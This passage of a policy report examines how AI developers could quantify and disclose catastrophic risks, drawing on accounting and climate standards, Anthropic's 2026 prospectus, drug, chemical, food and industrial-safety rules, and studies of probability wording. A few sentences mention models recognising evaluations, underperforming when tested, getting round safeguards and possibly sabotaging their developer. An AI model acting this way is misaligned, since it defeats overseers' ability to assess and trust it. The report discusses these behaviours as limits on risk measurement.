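Companies in Europe and many other places follow a different standard, IAS 37, which treats a loss as probable if it is more likely than not. A French company would normally record a charge for a lawsuit it has a 60% chance of losing, while an American company might disclose it only in the notes. If every amount in a range is equally likely, IAS 37 uses the midpoint, so the developer facing the distributor's lawsuit would record a charge of $25 million, compared with $10 million under the American rule.

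IAS 37 also leaves companies less room to claim that an amount can't be estimated. It assumes that, except in extremely rare cases, a company can determine a range of outcomes and so make a reliable enough estimate. For a possible loss that doesn't qualify for a charge, the company must estimate the financial effect where practicable, or state that doing so isn't practicable.

A separate exemption lets a company withhold figures that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute. If the distributor learned that the developer expected to pay $25 million, it would be unlikely to settle for $12 million. The company must still describe the general nature of the dispute, state that it has withheld information and explain why. This exemption, too, is meant only for extremely rare cases.

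The exemption applies only to disclosure. The company must still estimate the loss and include the charge in its accounts, where its auditors can check it. This is stricter than California's rule on redactions, which does not require a developer to calculate the number at all.

### Three exemptions in the climate standards

Climate reports are closer to AI risk disclosures than disclosures about lawsuits are, because they deal with events that haven't happened yet. In 2023, the International Sustainability Standards Board issued IFRS S1, which covers sustainability risks in general, and IFRS S2, which covers climate. Companies have to use these standards only where a country or stock exchange requires it. A company using them must report how each important risk affects its finances in the current year and in the future, and may give a single amount or a range.

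It may leave out the numbers for any of three reasons.

| Reason | Applies to | Example for a company with data centres |
|---|---|---|
| The effects are not separately identifiable | Current and future effects | It replaces old cooling equipment partly because of hotter summers and partly because the equipment is worn out |
| Measurement uncertainty is so high that a number would not be useful | Current and future effects | Its costs in 2045 depend on a carbon price that no government has set |
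| The company lacks the skills, capabilities or resources | Future effects only | It is small and employs nobody who can model droughts |

A company that uses one of these exemptions must explain why it has given no number. It must also describe the effects in words and name the lines in its accounts likely to change, such as depreciation or energy costs. It must give a figure for the combined effect of the risk and other factors, unless that figure wouldn't be useful either. The company with the cooling equipment might write: "We can't separate the cost of hotter summers from routine replacement. Together they will cost $40 million to $60 million by 2030, mostly in capital spending."

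That last requirement would suit AI developers well. A developer may be unable to separate its model's contribution to online fraud from that of rival models, because criminals use several and rarely say which. By analogy with the climate standards, it would say so and then estimate the total losses from all AI-enabled fraud, though readers would still not know the marginal risk from its model.

The exemption for high uncertainty depends on whether a number would be useful, and even a wide range can be. Under the earlier calculation, a €1 million safeguard against the power cut was worth buying if the chance of an attack was above about 3.5%. A range of 0.1% to 3% spans a factor of thirty, but it settles that decision on financial grounds because all of it falls below the threshold, whereas the much narrower range of 3% to 4% includes the threshold and leaves the decision open. The standards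 set no numerical limit for "so high", so a company that wants to avoid giving a number has plenty of room to argue that its uncertainty qualifies. A reviewer could respond by naming a decision that the range would settle.

A company worth more than a trillion dollars would struggle to claim that it lacked the resources to quantify a risk. It might lack the skills for a new subject such as sabotage by models, but it could hire staff or contractors who have them.

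The board also allows companies to omit commercially sensitive information about opportunities, but not about risks. AI developers often cite commercial sensitivity in their frameworks and reports as a reason to withhold information about risks.

### The European standards and harm to other people

IFRS S1 and S2 are written for investors, so they cover how risks affect a company's prospects. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards, which the European Commission first adopted in 2023, also require companies to report their effects on people and the environment. Under the European standards, a company judges a possible harm by its severity and likelihood, and severity includes how many people the harm would affect and how hard it would be to reverse. For possible harm to human rights, severity takes precedence over likelihood, so a company can't dismiss a grave harm just because it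 seems improbable.

This part of general corporate reporting comes closest to the purpose of an AI risk disclosure. The standards let companies express the judgement in words and make numerical thresholds optional, so they don't settle whether to quantify.

The EU has since cut back the requirements. In July 2025 the Commission let the first group of reporting companies keep omitting the expected financial effects of certain sustainability risks for the 2025 and 2026 financial years. This temporary permission is much looser than the exemptions in IFRS S1 and S2, because a company can use it without showing that the effects are hard to estimate. In December 2025 the Commission's technical adviser, EFRAG, proposed shorter standards with exemptions similar to the IFRS ones. Amendments to the underlying law in early 2026 limited the reporting duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and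 annual turnover above €450 million.

### Why prospectuses describe risks in words

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which includes the prospectus. SEC rules require the company to describe the main factors that make the investment speculative or risky, but it doesn't have to state how likely any of the risks are. It must write the descriptions in plain English and group them under headings. If they run beyond 15 pages, it must add a summary of no more than two pages.

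Liability gives companies a reason not to volunteer a number. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement gets an important fact wrong or is misleading because it leaves one out. They usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that they relied on the statement. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company can't.

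In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour that protects a company from private lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong, if the company labels it as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings. The protection doesn't cover forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, because investors know least about a company when it first sells shares. A newly listed company may therefore have more protection for a forecast in its second annual report than for the same forecast in its prospectus.

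Suppose a developer writes in its prospectus that the chance of a serious safety incident is 2% a year, and one happens within months. The incident wouldn't prove the figure wrong, but investors' lawyers would search the company's emails for a higher estimate. If they found that an engineer had estimated 8%, they would ask why the company published 2%. If the company had written only that an incident "could" happen, the lawyers would have no published figure to compare with the engineer's estimate.

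This explains why lawyers are cautious, but it doesn't show that numbers are too dangerous to publish. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. The company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for the opinion and the omission makes the opinion misleading. Courts may also reject a claim over a forecast that came with specific warnings, even in an IPO. A probability published with its source, its range and the main disagreement among staff would be much easier to defend than 2% stated alone.

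Vague words carry some legal risk too. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue Facebook over a warning that people might misuse its users' data, because the company allegedly already knew that a firm had done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it. A company that writes "could" about something that has already happened may mislead investors, so it has good reason to report past incidents as facts.

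### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the first prospectus from a company whose main business is frontier models. Its risk factors, which begin on page 26, contain 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Reading Anthropic's at 250 words a minute would take an investor more than four and a half hours.

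In the one sentence that contains its central warning, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if companies don't develop and run it with appropriate safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The wording matters because Anthropic tells investors that people have this concern but doesn't say, in that sentence, whether the company agrees.

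Other warnings are more definite. Anthropic states that its most capable models have already shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people developing chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Mills reports that the company also discloses the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. These statements describe past events, so the company can check them, and investors could sue if it left them out.

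The warnings about catastrophe quoted by ABC News, Mills and Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) include no probabilities, but people at Anthropic have given some elsewhere. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade, according to The Business Times' *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*.

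Anthropic would have had fair reasons not to copy these figures into the prospectus. They are personal opinions about the risk from all companies' AI, so they don't measure how much Anthropic's models add to it. Amodei's range, as Nolan reports it, has no time limit. But an investor who reads that "concerns have been raised" would probably not guess that the chief executive's own estimate starts at one in ten. Anthropic could have reported the range as his opinion, with the definition and the reasons for doubting it.

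The company gives some reasons why it cannot make a better estimate. In a September draft that Reuters reviewed, it said that models may recognise when someone is evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan quotes a related warning that the company's ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline". Both are the kind of specific reason the SEC staff wanted from the banks, although the second suggests that the obstacle will grow.

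Anthropic also describes severity in words, warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This implies a very large loss but gives no amount. The company could also have disclosed how much cover it has bought and the most that insurers offered to sell it. Those figures would show investors roughly where uninsured losses begin, though they wouldn't measure the harm.

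A description without numbers is harder to justify for harms that developers can already collect data on, which they cannot do for extinction. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company's admission that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". That is true, but people already use AI regularly, so a developer could count how many users show signs of distress in their conversations, or follow a sample of them for a year.

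Anthropic gives exact figures for money it owes under contracts. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the 2 November version puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. But Reuters found no figure for spending on safety research in the September draft, though the company could presumably calculate one. Anthropic had said earlier that month that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July.

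### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. The Business Times counts about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%. Anthropic's September draft had roughly 80 pages of risk factors out of 261, or 31%. One might have expected SpaceX to need more pages than Anthropic, because it also builds rockets and runs a satellite network.

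The difference may reflect how much each business depends on AI, how worried its managers are, or how cautious its lawyers were. Page counts can't separate these explanations or show that Anthropic's models are twice as dangerous as xAI's. If investors or regulators treated a long list of risks as a sign of danger, companies would start writing shorter lists.

OpenAI's prospectus isn't available for comparison because the company filed its paperwork confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the company has delayed the offering to address safety concerns. American rules require a company to make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, so readers should eventually be able to see whether OpenAI gives any likelihoods.

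### Whose losses count

Investors were not deterred. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reports that Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The price reveals very little about how likely investors think a catastrophe is. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. The same is true of supermarket shares, so even an investor who believes Amodei's estimate gains nothing by buying those instead.

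A smaller disaster would affect the choice, because it could ruin Anthropic and leave the supermarket unharmed. But shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an incident that causes $5 trillion of damage and makes Anthropic's shares worthless. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is 1% of the shares' $1.5 trillion value, or $15 billion. Even a prospectus with an accurate estimate of the risk to investors would leave out at least $35 billion of expected harm to other people.

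In another respect, a prospectus covers more than a developer's safety report would. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted by the Indian business newspaper Mint, that an incident involving any company's frontier AI could damage the reputation of the whole industry. An investor in Anthropic can lose money because of an incident with a rival's model, which a report on the risks of Anthropic's own models would normally leave out. An estimate copied from one document into the other could therefore be too high or too low.

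The gap is more noticeable at Anthropic because it is a public benefit corporation. By its own description, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people its conduct materially affects, and against its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Directors can't do that without some view of how much harm those people might suffer. But the duty applies to how they run the company, and the rules on risk factors don't require them to publish that view.

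Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the first contains little about the risks to people other than investors. The reports required by the EU code and the state laws, and Anthropic's own periodic risk reports, already disclose some of those risks. But a member of the public who finds one of these reports misleading doesn't have a shareholder's right to sue under the Securities Act.

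## Grounds for not quantifying in medicines, chemicals, food and industrial safety

Medicines, chemicals, food and industrial plants can injure patients, workers, neighbours and others who cannot check the evidence themselves. The rules on disclosing these harms are therefore closer in purpose to AI risk disclosure than prospectus rules are. Some also specify the precautions a company must take when nobody can quantify the harm.

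### Medicines

Every medicine sold in the EU has a summary of product characteristics, a document for doctors that lists its side effects. Under the European Commission's guideline, the company must put each side effect in a frequency band.

| Term | Share of patients who have the effect |
|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more |
| Common | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | From 1 in 1,000 to just under 1 in 100 |
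| Rare | From 1 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 |

These frequency words are semi-quantitative estimates, although patients often misread them. A company may give the frequency as "not known" only in exceptional cases, when the available data don't allow an estimate, and it must still list the side effect.

The guideline gives companies a way to avoid writing "not known" for the frequency of an effect that appeared only after the medicine went on sale. The company adds up all the people in studies that could have detected the effect and divides 3 by the total, the same calculation that gave a 1% bound for 300 clean trials of a model. If none of 3,600 people had the effect, the upper limit is 1 in 1,200, and the company must use the frequency band that contains this limit, which is "rare".

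If the company had studied only 300 people, the limit would be 1 in 100 and it would have to call the effect "common", even though nobody in its studies had it. To call the effect "very rare", it would need to have studied more than 30,000 people. Having to use a more alarming word when it has little data gives the company a reason to collect more, which an AI developer lacks if it can write "we have seen no evidence of this".

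The guideline also bars companies from writing that a medicine is "well tolerated", that a particular side effect does not occur, or that nobody has proved the medicine caused it. They must list an effect once a causal link is a reasonable possibility. They should also mention rare or delayed effects of similar medicines, even if no one has yet seen them with this one, and say where the warning comes from. An AI developer could do the same for a behaviour that researchers have seen only in rival models.

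The frequency bands cover every patient who has the effect, including those who would have had it without the medicine. If 6% of patients on a medicine get headaches and 4% on a placebo do, the company writes "common" based on the 6% and may add the 4% for comparison. A European Medicines Agency (EMA) model text for cancer medicines warns that the disease or another drug may have caused some of the events.

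### Why incident reports don't give a rate

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects at any time, but companies are not allowed to use the rate of these reports to choose a frequency band. Calculating a frequency requires the number of cases and the number of people who took the medicine, and the reports provide neither. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of how many side effects go unreported. The median share unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

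Suppose a company receives 40 reports of liver damage and knows from its sales that between 500,000 and one million people took the medicine. Dividing 40 by either number makes the effect look "very rare". But if 82% of cases went unreported, there were about 220, and if 98% did, there were 2,000. The true frequency could be anywhere from 1 in 4,500, which is "rare", to 1 in 250, which is "uncommon".

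Reports of AI incidents have the same gaps. The victim of a phone scam may not realise that the voice was artificial, and is even less likely to know which company's model produced it. The number of reports also depends on press attention and on how hard each developer looks for them. If one company reports ten incidents and another reports two, the first may simply have searched its records more carefully.

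Many developers have an advantage over drug companies because they keep records of how people use their products. A developer could randomly sample 100,000 conversations and count those in which someone seems to be preparing a fraud. If it found 12, it could publish a rate of 12 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 21. This rate would measure visible attempts rather than victims, but it would have a proper denominator.

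A frequency of "not known" doesn't automatically restrict a medicine's use. Under the guideline, lack of data alone should not lead to a contraindication (an instruction never to give the medicine to certain patients). Warnings depend mainly on how serious the effect is and whether doctors can do something about it. This approach is easier to defend for medicines than for AI, because a regulator weighs the trial results before a medicine goes on sale, while most AI models reach the public without a comparable review.

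### Chemicals

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies that make or import at least ten tonnes of a substance a year to assess its safety. *Annex I General Provisions for Assessing Substances and Preparing Chemical Safety Reports* (2018) also requires the company to assess exposure and risk if the substance falls into a listed hazard class or persists and builds up in the environment.

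Normally the company calculates a derived no-effect level, an exposure that people should not exceed. In an invented example, rats are unharmed by 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The company divides this by 100, a common allowance for differences between species and between people, and gets 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If workers absorb 0.2 milligrams per kilogram a day, their exposure is acceptable.

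When no such level exists or nobody can find one, the company must say so clearly and justify it in full, under the part of the annex reproduced in reachonline.eu's *Step 4*. It must also assess qualitatively how likely its safety measures are to prevent the harm.

Diisocyanates, which manufacturers use to make polyurethane foam, paints and glues, are an example. Breathing them can sensitise a worker's airways, after which a tiny amount may trigger asthma. The EU has estimated that they cause more than 5,000 new cases of occupational disease a year, so scientists have plenty of cases to study, but they have not found a dose that is safe for everyone.

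When a substance has a no-effect level, a company can stop adding controls once exposure is below it. Without one, the company doesn't know what exposure is low enough, so it has to reduce exposure as far as it can. Guidance from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, treats substances that sensitise the airways as a high hazard, which calls for measures such as closed equipment, restricted access and close supervision of maintenance. Since August 2023, workers in the EU have also had to complete training before they use products containing more than 0.1% diisocyanates.

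In 2024 the EU set a limit for diisocyanates in workplace air, although it still had not identified a safe dose. Lawmakers chose the limit for enforcement and don't claim that it protects every worker. An AI developer could set a similar limit without knowing how much help with a pathogen is safe. For example, it could decide that no more than one in 1,000 attempts to get past its safeguards may succeed, and test whether the safeguards meet that limit.

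Risk can also be estimated when no level of exposure is considered safe. For many substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA, scientists assume that any dose carries some risk, but companies can still estimate the dose at which one worker in 100,000 would develop cancer over a lifetime. Likewise, a developer that says no level of a dangerous ability is safe hasn't explained why it can't estimate the risk at the current level.

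### Food

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives scientific advice, and EU officials decide how to act on it. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) recommends that EFSA's assessors quantify the combined effect of as many uncertainties as they can.

The guidance rejects several common excuses for not quantifying. It holds that experts can give a probability for any well-defined question as long as some relevant evidence exists, and that experts who fear false precision should widen their range. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that a wide range can still be a guess. But an assessor who follows the guidance has to show the evidence and reasoning behind the range, so readers can at least judge how well supported the guess is.

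For any uncertainty that the number leaves out, the guidance requires assessors to describe its cause, which part of the assessment it affects, why they couldn't quantify it, what they assumed about it and how someone might reduce it. They must not call it "minor" or "unlikely". An assessor who can say that an uncertainty is minor has already judged its size, and should include that judgement in the number.

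In the invented power cut example, a developer could write: "We put the chance of a successful attack in the next twelve months at 0.5% to 8%. This assumes that the model performed at its full ability in our tests. Some models perform below their ability when they detect a test, and we cannot say how much this would change our estimate. We are developing tests that the model is less likely to detect." If the developer added that the effect was probably small, it would have to widen its range to reflect that view.

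An assessor who is very unsure can start with a range of 0% to 100% and remove the parts that aren't credible. If they can't remove any, they must report that the question is inconclusive. A developer that describes a risk as "low" has already removed the upper part of the range.

EFSA's standard probability scale would need changes for AI catastrophes. Its lowest step, "almost impossible", runs from 0% to 1%, so a chance of one in 200 gets the same label as one in a billion. EFSA allows assessors to use narrower ranges, and a developer would have to do so.

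Benford and colleagues also describe a calculation that suits scarce data. Suppose experts think there is less than a 10% chance that criminals will make more than 20 attempts on the distributor in a year, and less than a 5% chance that the success rate is above 0.5%. If neither limit is exceeded, the expected number of successful attacks is no more than 20 × 0.5%, or 0.1 a year. The chance that it is higher is therefore less than 10% + 5% = 15%. This holds even if the two factors are correlated, which caused so much trouble in the earlier simulation. However, the bound may be loose.

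In 2017, EFSA tried out a draft of the guidance in an opinion on pregnant farm animals, *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing*. The panel used expert elicitation to quantify the uncertainty in two of its questions and answered the others from the scientific literature. One of the two was whether a fetus in the last third of pregnancy can suffer, which nobody can measure directly. The experts put the chance at 1% to 33%. Since the panel could give a range for that question, a developer needs a good reason to give none for a cyberattack.

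A food additive can be banned when EFSA is unable to set a safe intake for it. In 2021 EFSA could not rule out that titanium dioxide, a white food colouring, damages DNA, so it could not set a safe daily intake and no longer considered the additive safe. The EU banned it from food the next year. British regulators disagreed with EFSA's conclusion and continued to allow it, which suggests that the ban depended both on the missing number and on how much doubt officials would accept.

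### Hazardous plants

The EU's Seveso III directive requires operators of the most hazardous chemical sites to send the authorities a safety report. Under its annex *Minimum data and information to be considered in the safety report* (2012), the report must describe possible major accidents and either "their probability or the conditions under which they occur". It must also assess how far the damage would spread and how severe it would be.

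Describing the conditions under which a harm could occur can be more useful than a vague word such as "unlikely", because readers can check whether those conditions hold. For the power cut, a developer might write: "An attack could succeed if the distributor's control software has a known flaw, the group includes someone who understands electrical equipment, and staff fail to notice the intrusion for several hours." The distributor could then fix the flaw. But readers can't tell from this statement how often all three conditions occur together, so it can't show that the risk is acceptable.

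In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decides how much quantification to expect from each site. Its inspectors consider the quantity and properties of the chemicals, the number of people nearby, the worst possible accident and the risk that remains after safety measures. HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for highly flammable liquids, which predates the current (2015) regulations, describes how these expectations rise with the hazard.

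| Level of hazard | What the operator would usually provide |
|---|---|
| Low | A description of the hazards and a comparison with recognised safety codes; it may not need to give the probability of an accident |
| Medium | Broad categories for likelihood and consequences |
| High | Numerical estimates of how often people would suffer a given level of harm, compared with set limits |

Even at the lowest level, the operator must estimate how many people its worst accident would kill or seriously injure. The inspector needs that figure to decide how hazardous the site is. An AI developer could likewise estimate the worst credible number of casualties first, then use that figure to decide how much work to put into estimating the probability. None of the AI laws and frameworks described earlier requires this.

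HSE's numerical limits cover likelihood as well as severity. The chance that a single major industrial activity kills 50 or more people should be below 1 in 5,000 a year. California's definition of catastrophic risk uses a similar number of casualties but gives no frequency. For a member of the public living near a site, HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth.

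When several sites endanger the same person, inspectors should apply the 1-in-10,000 limit to the combined risk. Five plants that each add a risk of 3 in 100,000 would together exceed the limit, although each is well below it alone. AI companies that measure their risk only against rival models have no such limit on the combined risk.

HSE's studies of Canvey Island, an area east of London with several refineries and fuel stores, show that risk estimates can lead to action without settling how much risk is acceptable. The first study, in 1978, found the risks unacceptable, and the companies agreed to reduce them without an agreed numerical limit. A second study, in 1981, found risks about 20 times lower, with a yearly risk of death of up to 3.5 in 100,000 for the most exposed residents. HSE decided that this was low enough, but critics disagreed, and HSE conceded that they could legitimately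 do so. Part of the fall came from better calculation methods rather than safer plants. If an AI developer reports that a risk has fallen, a reviewer should ask how much of the fall comes from a change in method.

When regulators match their demands to the hazard, operators are left unsure what they have to provide. Neilson and Nicholls report in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* that trade associations asked HSE in 2020 to clarify its expectations. Industry and regulators began writing a single guideline the following year. The approach is also awkward for AI, because the most serious harms usually have the least data.

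### Which reasons count, and what follows from a missing number

| Sector | Main accepted reason for giving no number | Does the missing number lead to stricter control? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | The available data don't allow an estimate | Not by itself; warnings depend on how serious the effect is |
| Chemicals | Nobody can find a safe level | Yes; the company must reduce exposure as far as it can |
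| Food | The experts can't exclude any probability | Officials decide; they banned titanium dioxide |
| Hazardous plants | The hazard is too small to justify the work | The operator must follow recognised codes; at a high-hazard site, it would normally need to supply the number |

All four sectors make some allowance for harms that nobody can estimate. Only the rules for hazardous plants explicitly allow a probability to be left out because estimating it may not be worth the effort, and only where the possible harm is limited. An AI developer therefore can't use that reason for not quantifying the risk of a catastrophe.

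The fear of misleading readers is a weaker reason not to quantify. The medicines guideline bars companies from publishing the number of reports they have received, because it soon goes out of date, but directs them to use a better figure from their studies. EFSA deals with false precision by using a wider range. Where publication would do harm, Seveso III lets operators remove sensitive material from the public version of a report, but the authorities still receive the full version.

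Stricter controls for chemicals with no established safe level give companies a reason to research one, since a defensible level might save them the cost of closed equipment. The controls also give companies a reason to publish a weak number to escape them, which is why REACH requires companies to fully justify a safe level as well as the absence of one. Under California's AI law, by contrast, a developer loses nothing by never calculating a probability.

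Strict control can replace a risk estimate only if someone can check that the control works. An inspector can measure diisocyanates in workshop air, and a developer that can't estimate the risk of a biological attack can measure how often testers get past its model's safeguards. But if the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, users can remove those safeguards on their own computers, so the developer has no control to offer in place of an estimate.

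## How to write a qualitative description that readers can use

A developer with a good reason for leaving out a number still has to describe the risk in words, and readers often interpret those words differently than the writer intended. Intelligence officers noticed this in the 1950s. Psychologists have since measured it among readers of climate reports, and climate scientists and intelligence agencies have adopted rules to reduce it.

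### How people read words for probability

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, whose board had worked on the report, what odds the phrase meant. As Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the planner had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the phrase, and their figures for the likelihood of an attack ranged from 20% to 80%.

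Ten years later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, reviewed the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. They put its chance of success at about 30% but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

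In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed analysts and policy staff and found that they generally agreed on what "probable" and a few equivalents meant, but disagreed a lot about other terms. A developer can run Kent's check on its own staff. Before a committee approves the word "low", each member writes down the probability they have in mind, and the committee compares the answers.

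The largest test of such words used reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues asked 25 groups of people, in 24 countries and 17 languages, to read sentences from the reports and estimate the probability that each was meant to convey. Their answers tended to be too close to 50%. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but most people put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University.

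Printing the numerical range beside the words helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of answers that matched the panel's definitions. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40% of people gave a matching answer even when they could see the figures. Budescu told them that participants' own beliefs about the climate may have influenced their answers. Strong opinions about AI may also affect how readers interpret a developer's risk estimates.

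An organisation can also base its definitions of probability words on what people already take them to mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) did this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, and in two studies readers understood the resulting numerical ranges better than the official ones. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors print a narrower range when the evidence supports it, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

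### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey roughly the same probability but draw attention to different outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents interpreted "unlikely" as a 24% chance on average and "there is a small possibility" as 19%. They also completed a sentence about a flood by choosing a reason. After "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20% after "a small possibility".

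The same people were also more likely to think that a scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists (48%, compared with 22% for "a small possibility"). In another experiment, participants guessed that 42 out of 100 scientists would agree that 3°C of warming was "unlikely", but that 59 would agree there was "a small probability" of it. When the statement gave a range of 10% to 33%, they guessed 62.

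The choice of phrase may also affect what people do. Juanchich and colleagues cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when told that a landslide was "unlikely" than when told that it had "a small probability". The effect on worry was less consistent, appearing in one climate experiment but not in another.

These participants were members of the public reading about climate and landslides, so regulators reading about AI might react differently. Still, a developer that wants people to prepare for a rare disaster has good reason to write "a small chance" and put the range beside it. Kent had likewise noticed that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the writer intended.

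### Whether numbers mislead decision-makers

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested the worry about false precision with 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people recruited online. In the first experiment, participants read invented proposals, such as a hostage rescue. Some saw analysts' judgements in words, such as "likely", and others saw the equivalent percentage, such as 65%. All participants then rated their support for acting, and for waiting to gather more information, on seven-point scales.

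Numbers did not make people readier to act, as they should have if they created a false impression of rigour. Among 199 officials who read a single rescue proposal, average support for acting was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The online participants were also more cautious with numbers. In the main group of 208 officials, who read three proposals, numbers made almost no difference to overall support for acting.

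Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that more caution isn't always better. The officials may also have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%, in which case seeing the percentage would have corrected their estimate. Either way, the results give little support to the fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless.

In the second experiment, participants answered 35 questions about foreign affairs, giving their probabilities in either words or percentages. Using percentages made their overconfidence worse, especially among the least accurate participants. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 officials. A developer could therefore train its specialists before asking them for probabilities.

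### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A company may worry that readers will trust it less if it admits how little it knows. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperatures. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third said the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

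| What participants read | Trust in the number (out of 7) | Trust in the report's writers (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.5 | 4.2 |

Only the verbal warning reduced trust by a statistically significant amount. In a second experiment, the warning again reduced trust in the number but not in the writers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,519 people in several countries about COVID-19 statistics and found that a numerical range reduced trust little or not at all.

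The first experiment suggests that "considerable uncertainty remains" is a poor sentence for a risk disclosure. The developer should say what is uncertain and, if it knows, by how much. The experiment doesn't show that careful descriptions lose readers' trust, because its verbal warning didn't include how much higher or lower the number might be.

### How the IPCC separates confidence from likelihood

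*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The likelihood scale has seven terms with numerical ranges, while the confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", without numbers. An earlier version of the guidance gave confidence levels numerical meanings, which made them easy to confuse with likelihood.

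To choose a confidence level, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about what it shows as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement allow more confidence. They must also write a "traceable account" of how they reached each important finding. The guidance suggests that, as in the IDEA protocol, authors write down their own judgements before discussing them.

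How much the authors know determines which scale they may use. The right-hand column below applies each case to AI.

| What the authors know | What they should normally give | Example for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little to measure the process | Ratings of evidence and agreement, without a confidence level | Whether the model would ever sabotage its developer |
| The direction of an effect, but not its size | Confidence, if possible | The model will make phishing more common |
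| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, with the assumptions | Tens of attempted attacks a year, not thousands |
| A range | The likelihood of that range, if possible; otherwise confidence | Damage of €10 million to €160 million |
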